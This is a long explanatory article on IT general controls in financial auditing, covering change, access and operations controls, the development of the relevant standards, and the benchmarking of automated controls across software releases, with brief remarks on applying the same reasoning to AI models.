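# Auditing Change Control Instead of Every Software Version: IT General Controls and Their Application to AI Models

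## General controls, application controls and the audit they serve

IT general controls (ITGCs) are the procedures an organization uses to manage changes to its programs, access to its programs and data, and the daily operation of its computers. Financial auditors test them because most bookkeeping now happens in software, and the software keeps changing. An auditor who has checked that a program works seldom repeats the check after every update. Instead, the auditor examines how the company makes and releases updates, who can make them and how the system runs, and infers from this that the program still works.

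### A match that changes every two weeks

An imaginary manufacturer buys parts from several hundred suppliers. Its purchasing program keeps three records of each purchase: the order, which fixes quantity and price; the delivery record, which the warehouse enters when the goods arrive; and the supplier's invoice. The program compares the three before releasing a payment. If the company ordered 100 valves at $40 each, received 90 and got an invoice for 100, the program holds the $4,000 invoice until someone accounts for the missing ten. Accountants call this a three-way match. It is an application control, meaning a check built into one program, and it runs automatically on every invoice.

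Testing the match once takes little work. The auditor enters one invoice with too high a price, one with too large a quantity, one for goods that never arrived and one that is in order, and checks whether the program stops the right ones. One test of each case is enough because the program handles identical cases the same way. A clerk comparing paper documents may be less careful on some days than on others, so the auditor of a manual control has to sample many transactions. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *GAIT Methodology* (2007), a guide to deciding which ITGCs a company needs to test, states that a sample of one is enough only if effective ITGCs keep the program working consistently for the rest of the year, and that any comparison with manual controls should include the cost of testing those ITGCs.

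Suppose the manufacturer releases a new version of the system every two weeks, or 26 a year. If the system contains 30 automated controls that matter to the accounts, testing each of them after each release means 780 tests a year for just one of several systems. Most of these versions will also have been replaced by the time the auditor arrives, so testing the one that ran in April would require rebuilding it with April's settings and reference tables. Most of the tests would be wasted because most releases don't affect the match, but it is hard to know which ones do. A change to a shared routine for converting currencies can alter the match even if no developer intended it to.

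Direct re-testing suits small programs that rarely change. The Institute of Internal Auditors suggests that where a program contains only a few automated controls, testing them more often, for example at each quarter-end, might cost less than relying on ITGCs. Quarterly testing would cover only four of the manufacturer's 26 versions, however, and could miss a fault introduced in one release and removed two releases later.

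### What general controls protect

KPMG's *Internal control over financial reporting Handbook* (2025), written for company managers, describes ITGCs as controls over IT processes that support the continued effective operation of automated controls and the integrity of the data in the system. Many application controls depend on the same ITGCs. If all 30 automated controls in the purchasing system go through one release procedure, a weakness in that procedure could affect all 30.

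General controls usually fall into three areas: program changes, access, and computer operations. (KPMG adds a fourth, the purchase and development of new systems, which matters mainly in years when a company adopts one.) A failure in any of the three could make the match unreliable.

The most obvious failure is in the controls over program changes. For example, a developer rewrites the comparison to make it faster, but the new version skips the quantity check whenever an order arrives in two deliveries, and nobody tests that case before release. A change to settings can also cause a failure, even if the code stays the same. Many such programs allow small price differences, and if someone raises the limit from 2 percent to 20 percent in a settings table, the program approves invoices that it used to hold. KPMG therefore treats unapproved or faulty changes to settings as a risk, as it does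 changes to the program itself.

Access failures can let someone falsify records without changing code or settings. If someone with direct write access to the database changes the delivered quantity from 90 to 100, the match still works correctly but approves the invoice against a false record. Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB, 2020) says that ITGCs at the database layer typically address unauthorized updates to financial information through direct access or a script. KPMG gives a similar example at the operating system level, where the most powerful account on a UNIX machine can alter the company's master list of suppliers without going through the purchasing program's security.

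Operations covers whether jobs run on schedule and on the right data. The manufacturer's match depends on a nightly job that copies delivery records from the warehouse system. If the job stops halfway, the match finds no delivery record for some goods that arrived and holds valid invoices. If the job loads the same file twice, one delivery can appear as two, and a duplicate invoice may get through.

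As the access and operations cases show, an auditor who tested all 26 versions of the program would still not learn that someone had edited the delivery records or that the nightly job had run twice.

Not every IT failure threatens the accounts, however. The Institute of Internal Auditors points out that normal operations expose many failures immediately. A network worm or a bad operating-system patch tends to stop the whole application, and people notice. A half-finished nightly job also gets noticed, because unpaid suppliers call. The failures that matter to an auditor let the system keep running and producing plausible but wrong figures. The Institute advises against routinely testing controls at every layer because these failures are more likely in the application and its database than in the operating system or network.

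### Two opinions in one audit

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of companies listed in the United States. Many of these companies receive two opinions from their auditor each year. One is on whether the financial statements present fairly, in all material respects, the company's position and results. The other is on internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), which Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires to be assessed annually.

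The PCAOB's *AS 2201* (2007), the standard for combined audits of financial statements and internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), defines ICFR as a process that a company's top executives design or supervise to give reasonable assurance that its financial reporting is reliable. The process includes keeping accurate records, making payments only as management has authorized, and preventing or promptly detecting unauthorized use of assets that could materially affect the financial statements. The three-way match serves all of these purposes. Amendments to the standard that take effect on December 15, 2026 do not change its definitions.

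Reasonable assurance is a high level of assurance that falls short of certainty. To judge weaknesses, the PCAOB asks how sure a careful official would want to be if the business were his or her own. It explains that assurance falls short of certainty because people make mistakes, colleagues can collude, and managers can override the controls they are responsible for.

The two opinions cover different periods. The opinion on ICFR applies to a single date, usually the last day of the financial year, and the auditor needs evidence that the controls worked for a sufficient period before it, which may be shorter than the year. The opinion on the financial statements covers the whole year's transactions. To rely on a control for this opinion, and so do less checking of individual balances and payments, the auditor needs evidence that the control worked throughout the period of reliance.

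Suppose that a release on March 3 breaks the manufacturer's quantity check, a release on June 9 repairs it, and the company then tightens its testing of new versions. By December 31 the controls may well be effective, and the auditor can say so. But the match provides no evidence about purchases made between the two releases, so the auditor has to compare a sample of those invoices with the warehouse's records. KPMG likewise advises managers to test ITGCs across the whole year, even though their own report on ICFR covers only the last day, because the automated controls that ITGCs support run all year.

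However well controls perform, the PCAOB requires some direct checking of every relevant assertion in the financial statements, such as that the recorded debts exist or that none are missing. An auditor who finds no wrong payments also cannot conclude from this that the match works, and must test the control itself.

### From a missing signature to a material weakness

A control can fail in its design or in its operation. The design is deficient if the control would miss its objective even when everyone followed it. For example, the manufacturer's rules might require an approval before each release but allow developers to approve their own work. The operation is deficient if the rules are sound but people do not follow them, or if the approver lacks the authority or competence to judge what is being approved. An auditor can usually assess design by following a single transaction through the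 process, asking questions and reading documents. Assessing operation takes more evidence, and the PCAOB does not accept asking people as sufficient evidence alone.

Suppose an auditor samples 25 of the year's program changes and finds that one has no record of a test. That is a deviation, meaning a sampled case in which the control did not operate or left no evidence that it did. It does not show that the program is wrong, since the developer may have tested the change and forgotten to file the result, or may have skipped the test and the program may work anyway. The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective despite some deviations, and leaves the auditor to judge what a deviation implies. KPMG is stricter with managers who test one change procedure across several systems as a single population. Any deviation then counts as a deficiency for all the systems, including those where the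 sample found none. The reasoning is that managers who claim a common procedure in order to test less cannot then treat its failures as limited to one system.

A deficiency exists when the design or operation of a control does not allow staff, in the normal course of their work, to prevent or detect misstatements in good time. Most deficiencies are minor. A significant deficiency is one that deserves the attention of those who oversee the company's financial reporting. The most serious kind is a material weakness, a deficiency or combination of deficiencies that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will go uncaught. "Material" means large or important enough to matter to someone relying on the accounts. KPMG calls "reasonable possibility" a low threshold, met by anything more than a remote chance.

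The severity of a control weakness thus depends on the errors it could allow, and any error that has already happened only sets a minimum. In one of KPMG's worked examples, a company tripled in size without hiring enough accountants. Its managers saw the strain but judged it to be less than a material weakness, partly because no one had found a misstatement. Material errors surfaced later, and the company had to restate its accounts. According to KPMG, the managers' judgment was wrong even before the errors surfaced, because they had treated the lack of known misstatements as a measure of the risk.

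If a company has even one material weakness at year-end, the auditor must give an adverse opinion on ICFR. The financial statements may still be right, and the auditor can say so in the same report after checking the figures by other means.

### What a failed general control takes away

ITGCs affect the accounts indirectly, through a chain described by the Institute of Internal Auditors. For the manufacturer, the chain would start with a manager reviewing test results before each release. These reviews achieve an objective, that no untested change goes live. Meeting that objective keeps a function of the software working, here the comparison of quantities. The function supports a business control, that the company pays only for what it received, and that control keeps purchases and debts to suppliers correctly stated. A skipped review does not change any figure in the ledger by itself. For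 the accounts to be wrong, the change must also be faulty, the fault must affect the comparison, a bad invoice must arrive, and everyone downstream must miss the error.

The test in February showed that the match worked then, and the auditor relied on the release procedure to conclude that it still worked in November. When that procedure fails, the match may still be flawless, but the auditor no longer has evidence of it. KPMG therefore treats the application controls that depend on a failed ITGC as deficient too, unless another ITGC covers the same risk. The failed ITGC is then generally as serious as the deficiencies in those controls combined.

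A company can sometimes reduce the effect of a deficient ITGC. KPMG gives the example of a system in which developers were able to put changes straight into live use. Managers can review a complete and accurate log of changes for the period. If the log contains no changes by developers, that is evidence that the automated controls kept working. The ITGC is still deficient, but the consequences may be less serious.

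Manual checks do not always make up for failed ITGCs. In another of KPMG's examples, the ITGCs over the application that records revenue fail, and the company relies instead on reconciling that application's detailed records with its general ledger. The reconciliation does not compensate for the failure, because it provides no evidence that the detailed records were right. The manufacturer would have the same problem. If it overpaid an invoice, the same wrong amount would appear in both the supplier records and the general ledger, so the two would agree. A physical count of the valves in the warehouse would be a better substitute because it provides evidence from outside the software.

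Opinions differ on how serious an ITGC failure is. The Institute of Internal Auditors recalled that in the first years of Section 404, companies often reported that programmers had access to live code. Closer analysis, it said, often found little risk of a material error, because the programmers had little incentive to tamper and other controls would probably have caught the result. The Institute gave no figures. A lack of incentive also makes only fraud less likely, and a programmer can still break the quantity check by accident. Whether such an accident is caught depends on the other controls, whose strength varies from company to company.

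By December 31 the manufacturer is running release 26. The auditor tested the match on release 4, in February, and has not tested it since. The auditor knows about the twenty-two later releases only from the company's records of approvals, tests, access rights and scheduled jobs. Under certain conditions, the PCAOB allows auditors to carry the February result forward, a practice known as benchmarking, and people who want to audit AI models that change after release have begun to consider the same approach. In both cases, auditors need to know when evidence about the process that produces versions justifies a belief about a version nobody tested.

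## How the concept developed from SAS 48 to COBIT and GTAG

American auditors began to test general controls separately in the 1970s, when companies were giving up the paper records that auditors had relied on. Thirty years later the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made such testing routine, and companies began to test more of these controls than they needed to for their accounts. Most of the documents in this history address either the loss of paper records or the excess testing.

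### When the paper disappeared

Early computer audits mostly went around the computer. Auditors compared the input documents with the printed output and did not examine the program. This works as long as the input and output are both on paper.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which then wrote the standards for all American audits, addressed electronic data processing (EDP) in its third Statement on Auditing Standards (SAS 3), *Effects of EDP on the auditor's study and evaluation of internal control* (1974). SAS 3 starts from an older distinction between accounting controls, which auditors had to consider, and administrative controls, which they did not have to. It treated rules about who approves program changes as accounting controls, though they could easily have been classed as administrative. It then divided the accounting controls that involve computers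 into general controls and application controls.

The standard came a year after the collapse of Equity Funding, a Los Angeles financial company whose staff had used a computer system to create and maintain fictitious insurance policies. The case showed that people could use a computer to hide a large fraud, but change control would probably not have stopped this one because the managers ran it themselves.

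In the AICPA's *Management, Control and Audit of Advanced EDP Systems* (1977), a task force explained the practical difficulty of auditing computer systems. In a manual system, an auditor can look for signs of approval on the documents. A program that rejects bad data often leaves no visible sign that it ran, and accounting records on a computer "can be altered without leaving a trace." Computer records were also replacing copies of invoices and purchase orders, and the task force warned that they might be worth little as evidence unless the company controlled who could change them. Auditors could write their own programs, for example to search a year's sales for breaches of the credit policy, but they still depended on the client's machine if they ran the programs there. The task force expected auditors to rely more on controls as a result.

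Practice lagged behind. In June of the same year, the newsletter EDP Analyzer (1977) complained that computer controls got far too little attention and that internal auditors still tended to "audit around" the computer.

The GAO (1979), the audit agency of the US Congress, went further and issued one standard for reviewing general controls and another for reviewing application controls, both effective from January 1980. It reasoned that general controls normally apply to everything an installation processes, so auditors should evaluate them first and take the result into account when they review each application. The agency also worried that a weakness in one program could spread to others as programs became integrated. Payroll, personnel and labor-cost programs had once run separately, each with its own data, but by then the output of one fed the next with no human review.

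The GAO grouped general controls under organization, physical facilities and security, operating systems, and hardware, and did not yet have a separate category for change control. It covered the approval of program modifications in a third standard, which called on auditors to help review the design of new systems and of significant changes to old ones. An auditor following that standard would have examined each important change as the company made it, whereas today's auditor examines the procedure and a sample of the changes that went through it. The GAO conceded that its approach would not always be feasible, because outside auditors might need a special engagement to do the work.

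In 1984 the AICPA replaced SAS 3 with SAS 48, *Effects of computer processing on the examination of financial statements*. Computers had become too common to treat in a separate standard, so SAS 48 amended the general standards to cover them. When planning any audit, auditors now had to consider how the company processed its significant accounting information and whether they needed someone with specialized skills to judge the effect of that processing. SAS 48 did little to refine the idea of a general control, but it meant auditors could no longer leave computer processing to a specialist's separate review.

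### A catalogue and an argument

The auditing standards named types of general controls but did not describe what a good one looked like. The EDP Auditors Association had begun to fill this gap in 1977 with *Control Objectives*, a list of what a well-run computer department should achieve. The group renamed itself the Information Systems Audit and Control Association (ISACA) in 1994, and its list became COBIT (Control Objectives for Information and Related Technology) in 1996. Later editions were written for managers and boards as much as for auditors. The current edition, COBIT 2019, has 40 objectives. One covers managing IT changes, including emergency changes, and another covers acceptance testing and the move into production.

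COBIT is voluntary and covers many matters that don't affect the accounts, such as whether IT spending pays off. Once financial auditors know what could go wrong, they can use COBIT to identify specific controls to look for.

The AICPA returned to the subject in 2001 with SAS 94, *The Effect of Information Technology on the Auditor's Consideration of Internal Control*. By then, some transactions began and ended without paper. One of its examples is a company whose software orders goods by preset rules and pays for them based on its own receiving data, with no other record of the order or delivery. Another is a telephone company that logs calls, bills for them and books the revenue automatically. The AICPA warned that in such cases checking individual transactions may not be enough, however many the auditor checks, because the only evidence is electronic and is usually only as reliable as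 the controls over it. The auditor then has to test those controls.

Earlier, auditors could skip testing controls if they thought it would be inefficient. The Journal of Accountancy's *IT and the Audit* (2001) explained that an auditor who planned to skip these tests now had to be satisfied that the remaining tests would be effective. Skipping them was still reasonable for long-term debt, for example, where a company may have only a few loans and the lenders can confirm them.

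SAS 94 also contains the argument that the manufacturer's auditor relies on. Once an auditor has found that a programmed control works, the auditor can turn to other questions, such as whether changes to the program and its tables go through proper change controls, whether the company runs the authorized version, and whether other relevant general controls are effective. For packaged software that the company never modifies, confirming that nothing has changed may be enough.

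An unchanged program is unlikely to start behaving differently. It is less certain that a changed program still works just because the change went through the right steps, and the AICPA offered no measurements on that point. It did acknowledge that staff may misunderstand an order-entry system and design a faulty change to it, or that a programmer may misread a correct design. Once the error is in the program, it recurs in every transaction because of the same consistency that reduces the amount of testing needed.

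The PCAOB, which took over the standards for listed companies in 2003, kept the text of SAS 94 as part of its *AU Section 319*. When it wrote its own standard on assessing risk in 2010, *Auditing Standard No. 12*, it carried over the AICPA's examples of IT risks with little change.

### Two audits and too many tests

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after Enron and other large companies failed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave managers only general guidance on how to conduct the annual ICFR assessment required by Section 404. In June 2004, the SEC approved a more detailed standard, but it was written for auditors. Ramos and West (2004) told financial managers in *PCAOB Auditing Standard No. 2* that the standard required auditors to conduct two audits of each listed client, one of them new, and to judge the quality of the company's own assessment. Poor documentation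 counted as a deficiency. Managers therefore had good reason to design their testing around what the auditor would accept.

*Auditing Standard No. 2* also required auditors to gather new evidence each year. The PCAOB had considered but rejected letting them rotate their tests, checking some controls one year and others the next.

The Institute of Internal Auditors observed that the standard discussed ITGCs in little depth, and that companies had less guidance on which ones to test than they had for ordinary business controls. A company unsure which to test could work through a catalogue such as COBIT. Accountants call this a bottom-up approach because it starts from the existing controls, and it does not fully establish which ones matter to the accounts. A company using it can waste effort on network settings and still miss a report that the finance department depends on.

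In 2007, the PCAOB replaced Auditing Standard No. 2 with No. 5, which it later renumbered AS 2201. Auditors now work from the top down. They start with the financial statements, find the accounts and processes where a material error is reasonably possible, and use those to choose which controls to test. They no longer give an opinion on how well managers did their own assessment. The standard also set out the conditions for benchmarking.

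The Institute of Internal Auditors devoted the second of its Global Technology Audit Guides (GTAG), published in 2005 and revised since, to managing changes and patches. The guide was written for internal auditors, who look at whether the business keeps running as well as at its accounts. It directed them to approvals and test records, and also to results, which can be poor even when every change form is signed. The results it listed were unauthorized changes, unplanned outages, the share of changes that succeed, and the number of emergency fixes.

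### How GAIT narrows the field

The Institute's guide to choosing ITGCs, the *GAIT Methodology*, extends the top-down approach to the IT department. It starts from the results of the business analysis, a list of risks to the accounts and the main controls against them. Suppose the manufacturer risks paying for goods that never arrived, and its main control is the three-way match.

In the first phase, a team of business and IT staff lists the software functions on which the main controls depend, such as the match. Reports can also belong on the list, depending on how people use them. The Institute of Internal Auditors gives the example of an employee who reviews a report to find duplicate receipts. The employee should notice a wrong entry but cannot notice a missing one, so the team lists the program that produces the report. A ledger report used in a bank reconciliation does not belong on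 the list, because the reconciliation would promptly expose an error. The team also removes any automated control whose failure a manual control would catch in time.

The second phase sorts these functions by application. The purchasing system and the warehouse system are both in scope. The warehouse system is included even if it contains no important control, because someone could alter delivery records there without anyone downstream knowing. An application that has none of these functions and no data that could be altered unnoticed is out of scope, and its ITGCs need no testing for Section 404.

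The third phase is the core of the method. For each remaining application the team draws a grid of four technical layers and three IT processes, and considers for each cell whether a failure there is reasonably likely to cause a material error that nobody catches promptly. Before doing so it gathers signs of trouble, such as frequent emergency changes, a long backlog of urgent requests or high staff turnover. For the manufacturer's purchasing system the grid might look like this:

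| Layer | Change management | Operations | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | In: an untested release could drop the quantity check | In: a delivery file could load twice | In: someone could raise the price tolerance |
| Database | Out: a bad change to the table structure stops the program | Out: a full disk stops payments | In: someone could edit delivered quantities |
| Operating system | Out: a faulty patch stops the system | Out: staff notice a crash | Arguable: the most powerful account can alter the supplier list |
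| Network | Out: a wrong setting cuts the connection | Out: staff notice an outage | Out: a worm soon shows itself |

The team eliminates seven of the twelve cells. For each of the other five, it writes down the risk and an objective that would address it. In the top left cell, the objective is that staff test every program change and someone reviews and approves the results before release.

The team chooses controls only in the fourth phase, using COBIT or a similar catalogue. For that objective, the Institute of Internal Auditors suggests a separate test environment, a manager's approval of all test results, user testing of major changes, and senior review of emergency changes. The team doesn't test a control that serves none of the objectives, even if the control is sensible. In the last phase, the team checks whether a reasonable person would accept the overall result.

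GAIT depends heavily on the team's judgment of what is likely. In the arguable cell, a GAIT team might exclude the risk because few people hold such an account and none has a motive, but KPMG uses almost the same situation as an example of a real risk. The PCAOB has not settled such questions, and its policy is not to endorse outside guidance. Under GAIT, the team must at least write down its reasons, so an auditor who disagrees can see which cell to dispute.

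### The rules in force

Outside the United States, most auditors follow the International Standards on Auditing. ACCA, a British-based accountancy body, still taught the division into application controls and general controls under an earlier version of ISA 315, the standard on assessing risk. ISA 315 (Revised 2019), in force for financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2021, renamed application controls "information processing controls" and tied general controls more closely to them. The auditor works in much the same order as in GAIT, first identifying the controls that matter to the audit, then the applications they depend on, then the risks that arise from the use of IT in those applications, and finally the general controls that address those risks.

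The auditor must evaluate the design of the general controls at the end of that chain and confirm that the company has put them into practice. An auditor who plans to rely on the controls also tests whether they worked all year. A small company that runs standard accounting software and cannot alter its code may have very little change control to examine.

In 2021, the AICPA, which still sets the rules for audits of unlisted American companies, adopted nearly the same approach in SAS 145, after reviews of accounting firms' work had repeatedly found weak risk assessments. The standard applies to financial years ending on or after December 15, 2023.

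Listed companies in the United States remain under the PCAOB. Auditors can now run software over every payment in a year instead of sampling 25 or 60, and the board's most recent relevant change, in June 2024, amended its standards on evidence and on responding to risk to cover such work. The change applies to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, so 2026 is the first year affected for most companies. The board stressed that electronic information from a company is more reliable when its ITGCs and automated controls are effective. The amendments also cover electronic information that a company receives from outside and passes on to the auditor, such as a bank's records of its payments. The auditor has to understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, and then either test the controls over that handling or check directly whether the company altered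 anything. Even if the manufacturer's auditor compares all of the year's invoices with all of its delivery records, the comparison will not reveal a delivery quantity that someone changed from 90 to 100 before the auditor received the file.

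## The reasoning that carries a test result to later versions

The manufacturer's auditor tested the three-way match in February, on release 4, and wants to rely on that test for later releases. Auditors use the term "rolling forward" for extending the result to December of the same year. To do this, the auditor asks what has changed since February and gathers more evidence if the risk is high, the gap is long or the changes are significant. When the risk is low, the PCAOB accepts that asking staff may be enough. Benchmarking, strictly speaking, means relying on the test in later years' audits, and the PCAOB sets more conditions for it.

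### The premises

The conditions amount to an argument with three premises. It starts from a baseline, which is the last direct test of the control.

1. The control is entirely automated.
2. The general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations are effective, and the auditor continues to test them.
3. The auditor has verified that the control has not changed since the baseline.

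If all three hold, the auditor may conclude that the control is still effective without repeating last year's specific tests of it.

The PCAOB requires full automation because automated controls generally don't break down through human failure. The manufacturer's match qualifies, but the clerk's investigation of the invoices it holds does not.

The conclusion depends mostly on the third premise. If a program gave the right answers in February and is still the same program, it should give the same answers for the same invoices. The auditor still needs the company's general controls to be effective, because the evidence that nothing changed usually comes from the company's own systems. A log of changes is weak evidence if a developer can edit it or put a program into production without leaving an entry. The PCAOB therefore lets the amount of evidence vary with the strength of the company's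 change controls.

Staff guidance in the AUASB's *ASA 315 and the Auditor's Responsibilities for General IT Controls* (2022) describes a gap in general controls. An auditor tests a three-way match and the controls that stop privileged users from changing it without authorization, and finds that both work. However, nothing prevents unauthorized access to the database that stores the usernames and passwords of the people authorized to change the match. The staff conclude that the auditor may be unable to rely on the tests, although a manual review of the logs may show whether anyone altered the match. An intruder using a stolen password would appear in those logs under an authorized name, so the auditor would have to look for any change to the match, whoever seems to have made it.

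Benchmarking reduces only the testing of application controls, of which the manufacturer's purchasing system has 30. The AUASB's staff advise auditors to test general controls every year if they rely on them.

### Which controls suit benchmarking

The PCAOB considers a control more suitable if the auditor can trace it to a defined program, if the application changes little from one period to the next, and if the company has a reliable report of when it compiled the programs now in production. Compiling turns the code that developers write into a form the computer can run, and the system usually records the date. If the match program's compile date is earlier than the baseline, the program is probably the one the auditor tested.

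The manufacturer's match is a mixed case. It may sit in a single program, but if that program calls a shared routine for converting currencies, the auditor has to check the routine's date as well. Twenty-six releases a year also count against it, even if most of them don't change the match. If the company recompiles the whole system for each release, every program gets a new date every two weeks, and the report no longer shows which programs changed. The auditor would then need other evidence, such as a comparison of the code in the two versions.

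Purchased software is often a better candidate for benchmarking. The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective when the program has only a remote chance of changing, for example because the vendor doesn't let customers see or modify the source code. But customers can usually change the settings. Toshkoff and Sacramone's *Develop an Effective SAP Automated Controls Benchmarking Strategy* explains that in SAP, a widely used business system, companies set up many automated controls through configuration stored in tables. A program's compilation date doesn't show whether those tables have changed.

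### The same program with a different tolerance

The PCAOB warns that an automated control may depend on files, tables, data and parameters outside the program. For example, a calculation of interest income is accurate only if the table of interest rates it uses is accurate. The explanatory notes in *ISA (UK) 330 (Revised June 2016)*, issued by Britain's Financial Reporting Council, treat the tables and files that a program uses as part of the program. An auditor can expect an automated control to work consistently only while the program and those tables and files stay unchanged.

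Toshkoff and Sacramone, of the consultancy Protiviti, recommend setting a baseline in two steps. The tester first reads and records the system's settings, then enters transactions as an ordinary user would, to see whether the system enforces those settings. In year 1, the manufacturer's auditor finds a price tolerance of 2 percent in the settings table. The auditor then enters two invoices against an order for $4,000. The match accepts the one for $4,060 and holds the one for $4,300. On July 1 of year 2, someone in the purchasing department raises the tolerance to 10 percent.

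| | Year 1 | Year 2, after July 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation date of the match program | January 20, year 1 | January 20, year 1 |
| Price tolerance in the settings table | 2% | 10% |
| Highest invoice accepted on a $4,000 order | $4,080 | $4,400 |
| Invoice for $4,300 | Held | Paid |

The match is still entirely automated, and the general controls may still be effective, since a manager with the right authority may have approved and recorded the new tolerance. But the premise that the control has not changed is false, because the control includes the tolerance as well as the program, and only the program is the same. An auditor who checked only the program's compilation date would carry the old result forward, although repeating last year's test would now give a different result for the $4,300 invoice.

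The new tolerance may be a sensible business decision if staff were spending more time on small price differences than the differences were worth. But on orders of $20 million a year, it raises the maximum total overcharge that the match would let through from $400,000 to $2 million. The auditor has to decide whether such a loose match can still prevent a material error, and can't rely on last year's test to decide that.

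Comparing the tolerance with last year's record would reveal the change. Toshkoff and Sacramone consider this comparison sufficient in the years after the baseline, with no need to enter test invoices again if the settings match. But a comparison on a single date can miss a temporary change. If someone raised the tolerance in March and restored it in October, the auditor would find 2 percent in November. The opinion on the financial statements covers the whole year, so the auditor also needs a reliable log of changes to the table.

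### When to set a new baseline

A control can stop working even if nobody changes the program or its tables. The PCAOB gives the example of a control that assumes a file contains only positive amounts and becomes ineffective once the company begins to post credits there. This could happen to the manufacturer if its suppliers started issuing credits for returned valves. An auditor could verify every premise of the argument and still be wrong, because the conclusion also depends on the program receiving the kinds of transactions it was designed for.

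For this reason, among others, the PCAOB tells auditors to set a new baseline from time to time, but it sets no fixed interval. The auditor weighs how effective the IT controls are, what is known about changes to the specific programs, the scope and timing of other related tests, how serious an error would be, and whether the control is sensitive to changes in the business. A match that covers most of a company's spending would need a new test sooner than one that covers only stationery purchases.

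ISA 330, the international standard on responding to risk, limits the reuse of evidence from earlier audits. The AUASB's *ASA 330 The Auditor's Responses to Assessed Risks* (2021), the Australian version, conforms to it. Before reusing evidence, the auditor must check that the control has not changed significantly, and may not do this by asking questions alone. Even if nothing has changed, the auditor must test the control at least once in every third audit. An auditor who tests the match in year 1 can rely on that test in years 2 and 3 but must test again in year 4. The auditor must also test some controls each year instead of testing all of them in the first. If a control addresses a risk that the auditor has classed as significant, the auditor must test it in the current period rather than rely on earlier evidence.

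Unlike the PCAOB, ISA 330 allows auditors to reuse evidence about manual controls too. However, the FRC lists a significant manual element among the reasons to test a control sooner, along with weak general IT controls, weak monitoring and staff changes.

American practice seems to use a similar interval. Toshkoff and Sacramone write that three years is generally considered appropriate, though the PCAOB does not specify it, and that companies typically cannot benchmark controls in high-risk areas such as revenue. They offer no survey to support this, and their firm sells advice on the subject. The PCAOB tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that companies can't predict them, which gives auditors a reason not to follow a three-year schedule too regularly.

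The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes ISA 330, is now revising it. Its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) asks for comments by December 15, 2026. Its *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026) targets the last quarter of 2027 for the final text, which would take effect at least 18 months later. According to the AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), the draft clarifies that evidence from an earlier period may be appropriate and adds guidance on how emerging technologies might affect the consistency of automated controls. Full automation is a useful premise because of that consistency. If a control used an AI model that could treat the same invoice differently on two occasions, testing each case once would not be enough even for the baseline.

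### How small risks add up

The three-year limit counts audits, but the risk from software changes grows with the number of releases. Suppose that each release has a 1 percent chance of altering the match without anyone noticing. This figure is only an illustration. If the releases are independent, meaning that what happens in one does not affect the chances in another, the chance of at least one unnoticed alteration in *n* releases is

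1 − 0.99ⁿ

This comes to about 11 percent after 12 releases and 39 percent after 50. A company with quarterly releases takes three years to reach 12. The manufacturer makes 22 releases between its February test and the end of year 1, which brings the chance to 20 percent. By the end of year 3 it has made 74, and the chance is 52 percent. If better change controls cut the chance per release to 0.1 percent, the chance after 74 releases falls to 7 percent.

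Real releases are not independent. The same developers write them, and the same people test and approve them, so a weakness in the process can affect many releases. Suppose that one company in ten has a process so poor that each release has a 10 percent chance of altering a control unnoticed, while at the other nine the chance is zero. The average chance per release is still 1 percent, but after 50 releases about 10 percent of companies have had at least one alteration, instead of 39 percent, and these include nearly all of the companies with poor processes. The auditor's main task is then to find out which kind of company the client is, and testing the general controls can help.

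An alteration can also be harmless, and a later release can reverse a harmful one, so these are not the chances that the match is broken at year-end. They apply to an auditor who relies on the release process alone. An auditor who also confirms each year that the program, the shared routines and the tolerance are the same as at the baseline should notice most alterations.

### An unchanged control and a well-managed change

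An auditor may have evidence that the match did not change, or evidence that the company properly approved and tested every change. People often confuse the two, partly because the same records can support both. Benchmarking requires evidence that the match did not change. If it did change, evidence that the change was properly approved and tested gives only weaker support that the match still works. The developer who broke the quantity check for orders arriving in two deliveries could have had an approval and a passed test on file if nobody had thought to test a split delivery.

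This difference matters for AI models because a developer that releases new model weights has changed what it tested. Records of a careful update process can show that the developer managed the change well, but the new version still differs from the tested one.

Under the international standard, if a change affects the relevance of evidence from an earlier audit, the auditor must test the control in the current audit. The notes to the standard are less strict. In them the FRC suggests, as SAS 94 does, that an auditor who has found that an automated control works might test change controls and other general controls to confirm that it still does. The FRC adds that evidence that a control is in place, combined with evidence about general controls, may provide "substantial audit evidence" that the control works. Someone who read only the notes could conclude that well-managed changes are enough.

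In the FRC's example, a change that lets a company receive a new report from a system probably leaves the old evidence relevant, but a change to how the system accumulates or calculates data does not. The auditor therefore has to sort the changes into these two kinds, and good change records are very useful for this. They may show that 25 of the manufacturer's 26 releases in year 2 had nothing to do with the match, its tables or the routines it uses.

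Suppose the remaining one, release 14 in July, rewrote the comparison. The auditor must test the match directly, as the PCAOB requires for any control selected for testing. After assessing the new design, the auditor enters the same four kinds of invoice as in the original test. The auditor should also enter an invoice for a split delivery, since the rewrite may have affected those. If the match handles them all correctly, the auditor has a new baseline.

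The auditor may also need evidence about the old version. The PCAOB does not require tests of a replaced control for the year-end opinion on ICFR if the new control meets the same objectives and has run long enough for the auditor to test it. But the auditor does need evidence about the old version to rely on the match for purchases made between January and July. Last year's baseline can cover those months if the auditor verifies that the match did not change before release 14.

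The company's own tests can reduce this work. If the manufacturer's staff ran a full set of faulty invoices through release 14 before it went live and kept the results, the auditor has evidence about the match itself, which a manager's signature on a change form does not provide. The PCAOB allows auditors to use such work if the people who did it are competent and objective, though the auditor must do more of the work personally as the risk rises. A test by the developer who rewrote the comparison would count for less than the same test by an independent team.

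## How auditors test approval, testing and migration of changes

People carry out the procedure for changing the three-way match, so the procedure usually needs more testing than the match itself. The auditor follows one change through the procedure, then obtains a list of the year's changes and checks a sample for evidence that each change went through the required steps. The US federal audit manual that contains GAO's *FISCAM Security Management Questionnaire* (2026) directs auditors to consider whether a control operated at the relevant times, how consistently, and by whom or by what means.

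### Following one change

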